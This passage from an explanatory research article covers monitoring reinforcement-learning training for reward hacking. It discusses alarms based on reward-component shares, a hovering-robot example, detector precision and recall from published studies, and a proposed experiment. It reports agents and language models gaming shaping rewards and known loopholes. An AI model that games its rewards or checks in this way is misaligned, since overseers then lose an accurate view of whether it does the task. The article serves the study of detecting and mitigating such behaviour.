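The alarm goes off at check 7, after the agent has begun to fail. The side share first passes 25% at check 5, when the agent still succeeds every time, but the alarm requires three checks in a row above 25%. An influence reading could have warned the developer at check 3, when removing the side reward starts to change the preferred action from collecting to working. But until check 5 the difference is smaller than a 1% error in either value, so realistic value heads might give no earlier warning than the log.

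Because the alarm also requires a fall in success, it can never go off before an alarm based on success alone with the same 5-point limit. The component reading can prevent false alarms when success drops for another reason, and it can help a developer decide which weight to change. To act earlier as well, a developer could use two levels. When the side share passed 25%, at check 5, the program would save a copy of the agent and briefly train another copy without the side reward. At check 7, it would pause the main run.

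### A shaping reward that leads early

Suppose a robot earns 10 for lifting a cube and a shaping reward of 0.05 for every step its hand is near the cube but not yet holding it. Early in training, the robot hovers near the cube for all 100 steps of an episode and never lifts it. The side return is 5, the task return is zero and the side share is 100%. If this lasts for three checks, it sets off an alarm that accepts a stall in success as confirmation.

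If training continues, the robot may learn to grip. Suppose it lifts the cube in 90% of episodes after hovering for an average of 20 steps. The task return is then 9, the side return is 1, and the side share has fallen to 10%. Stopping the run at the alarm would have prevented this improvement.

A robot that is hovering now but will later learn to lift could have the same log as one that will hover forever. The baseline helps by showing how long healthy robots take to make their first successful lifts. If some take ten checks, the developer can require a longer stall before acting, but that also lets a real takeover last longer. The falling penalty's early influence in Bipedal Walker poses the same problem, because even the agents with a constant penalty weight learned to walk well.

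### Detection rates, delays and false alarms

No published study appears to report the detection rate, delay or false-alarm rate of an alarm based on component shares, values or influence. The nearest figures are in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), but its detectors compare the training reward with a separate measure of the true objective, among other signals. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The researchers measured precision, the fraction of alarms that were correct, and recall, the fraction of hacking episodes that a method caught.

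| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Six detectors combined | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Simple ratio threshold | 42.3% | 65.1% |

The combined system took between 8.7 and 15.2 episodes on average to detect hacking in three studies. These results come from simulations, and the preprint gives two different values for one of the system's overall accuracy measures, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

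Precision would drop sharply if hacking were less common. The published rates imply that the ratio threshold flagged about 24% of normal episodes and the combined system about 6%. If only 2% of episodes contained hacking and these rates stayed the same, about 5% of the ratio threshold's alarms and about 21% of the combined system's would be correct. Requiring several alarms in a row should reduce false alarms but can be too slow. In about a quarter of the cases Shihab and colleagues found, hacking began suddenly, within 10 to 20 episodes. If each check averages over 100 episodes, an agent could change completely before the second check.

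*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how accurately automatic systems could locate the start of reward hacking in six language-model training runs. It withheld the reward components from them because the components were part of the evidence used to establish the correct answer. General-purpose coding agents often detected that hacking had occurred but placed its start too early or too late. The study scored systems by the distance between the detected and actual start, a method that would also suit a test of component alarms.

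### The experiment that would supply the figures

Such a test should include runs in which a side reward takes over permanently, runs in which it leads early and then fades, and runs in which success falls for an unrelated reason, such as a learning rate that is too high. Researchers could produce all three in a small environment like collect-or-work, in Lunar Lander, and in a language model trained with a length reward.

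Researchers testing the readings would have to label takeovers by the side reward without using those readings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a language model as reward hacking when its training responses exploit a known loophole more often than they are correct, or when its accuracy falls below half that of the original model. To label takeovers, researchers could similarly compare task success with that of a run trained only on the task reward, and check whether removing the side reward restores success.

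The researchers should set every threshold on one group of runs and test it on new random seeds and at least one new environment. They should compare alarms based on component shares, values and influence with an alarm based only on the success rate. If the component alarms are no faster and raise no fewer false alarms, they are mainly useful for finding the cause. For each alarm, the researchers should report the fraction of takeovers it detects, the delay in training steps, how much the success rate falls during that delay, and the fraction of healthy runs it interrupts. Even if an alarm interrupts none of 20 healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes about 60 healthy runs with no interruptions.

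The researchers could use the same recordings to run the missing user study. Some engineers would watch each run with only the total return and success rate, and others would also see the component readings. They would all mark when they would intervene and which weight they would change. The researchers could then apply each change to a saved copy of the agent and measure how much task success it recovers.
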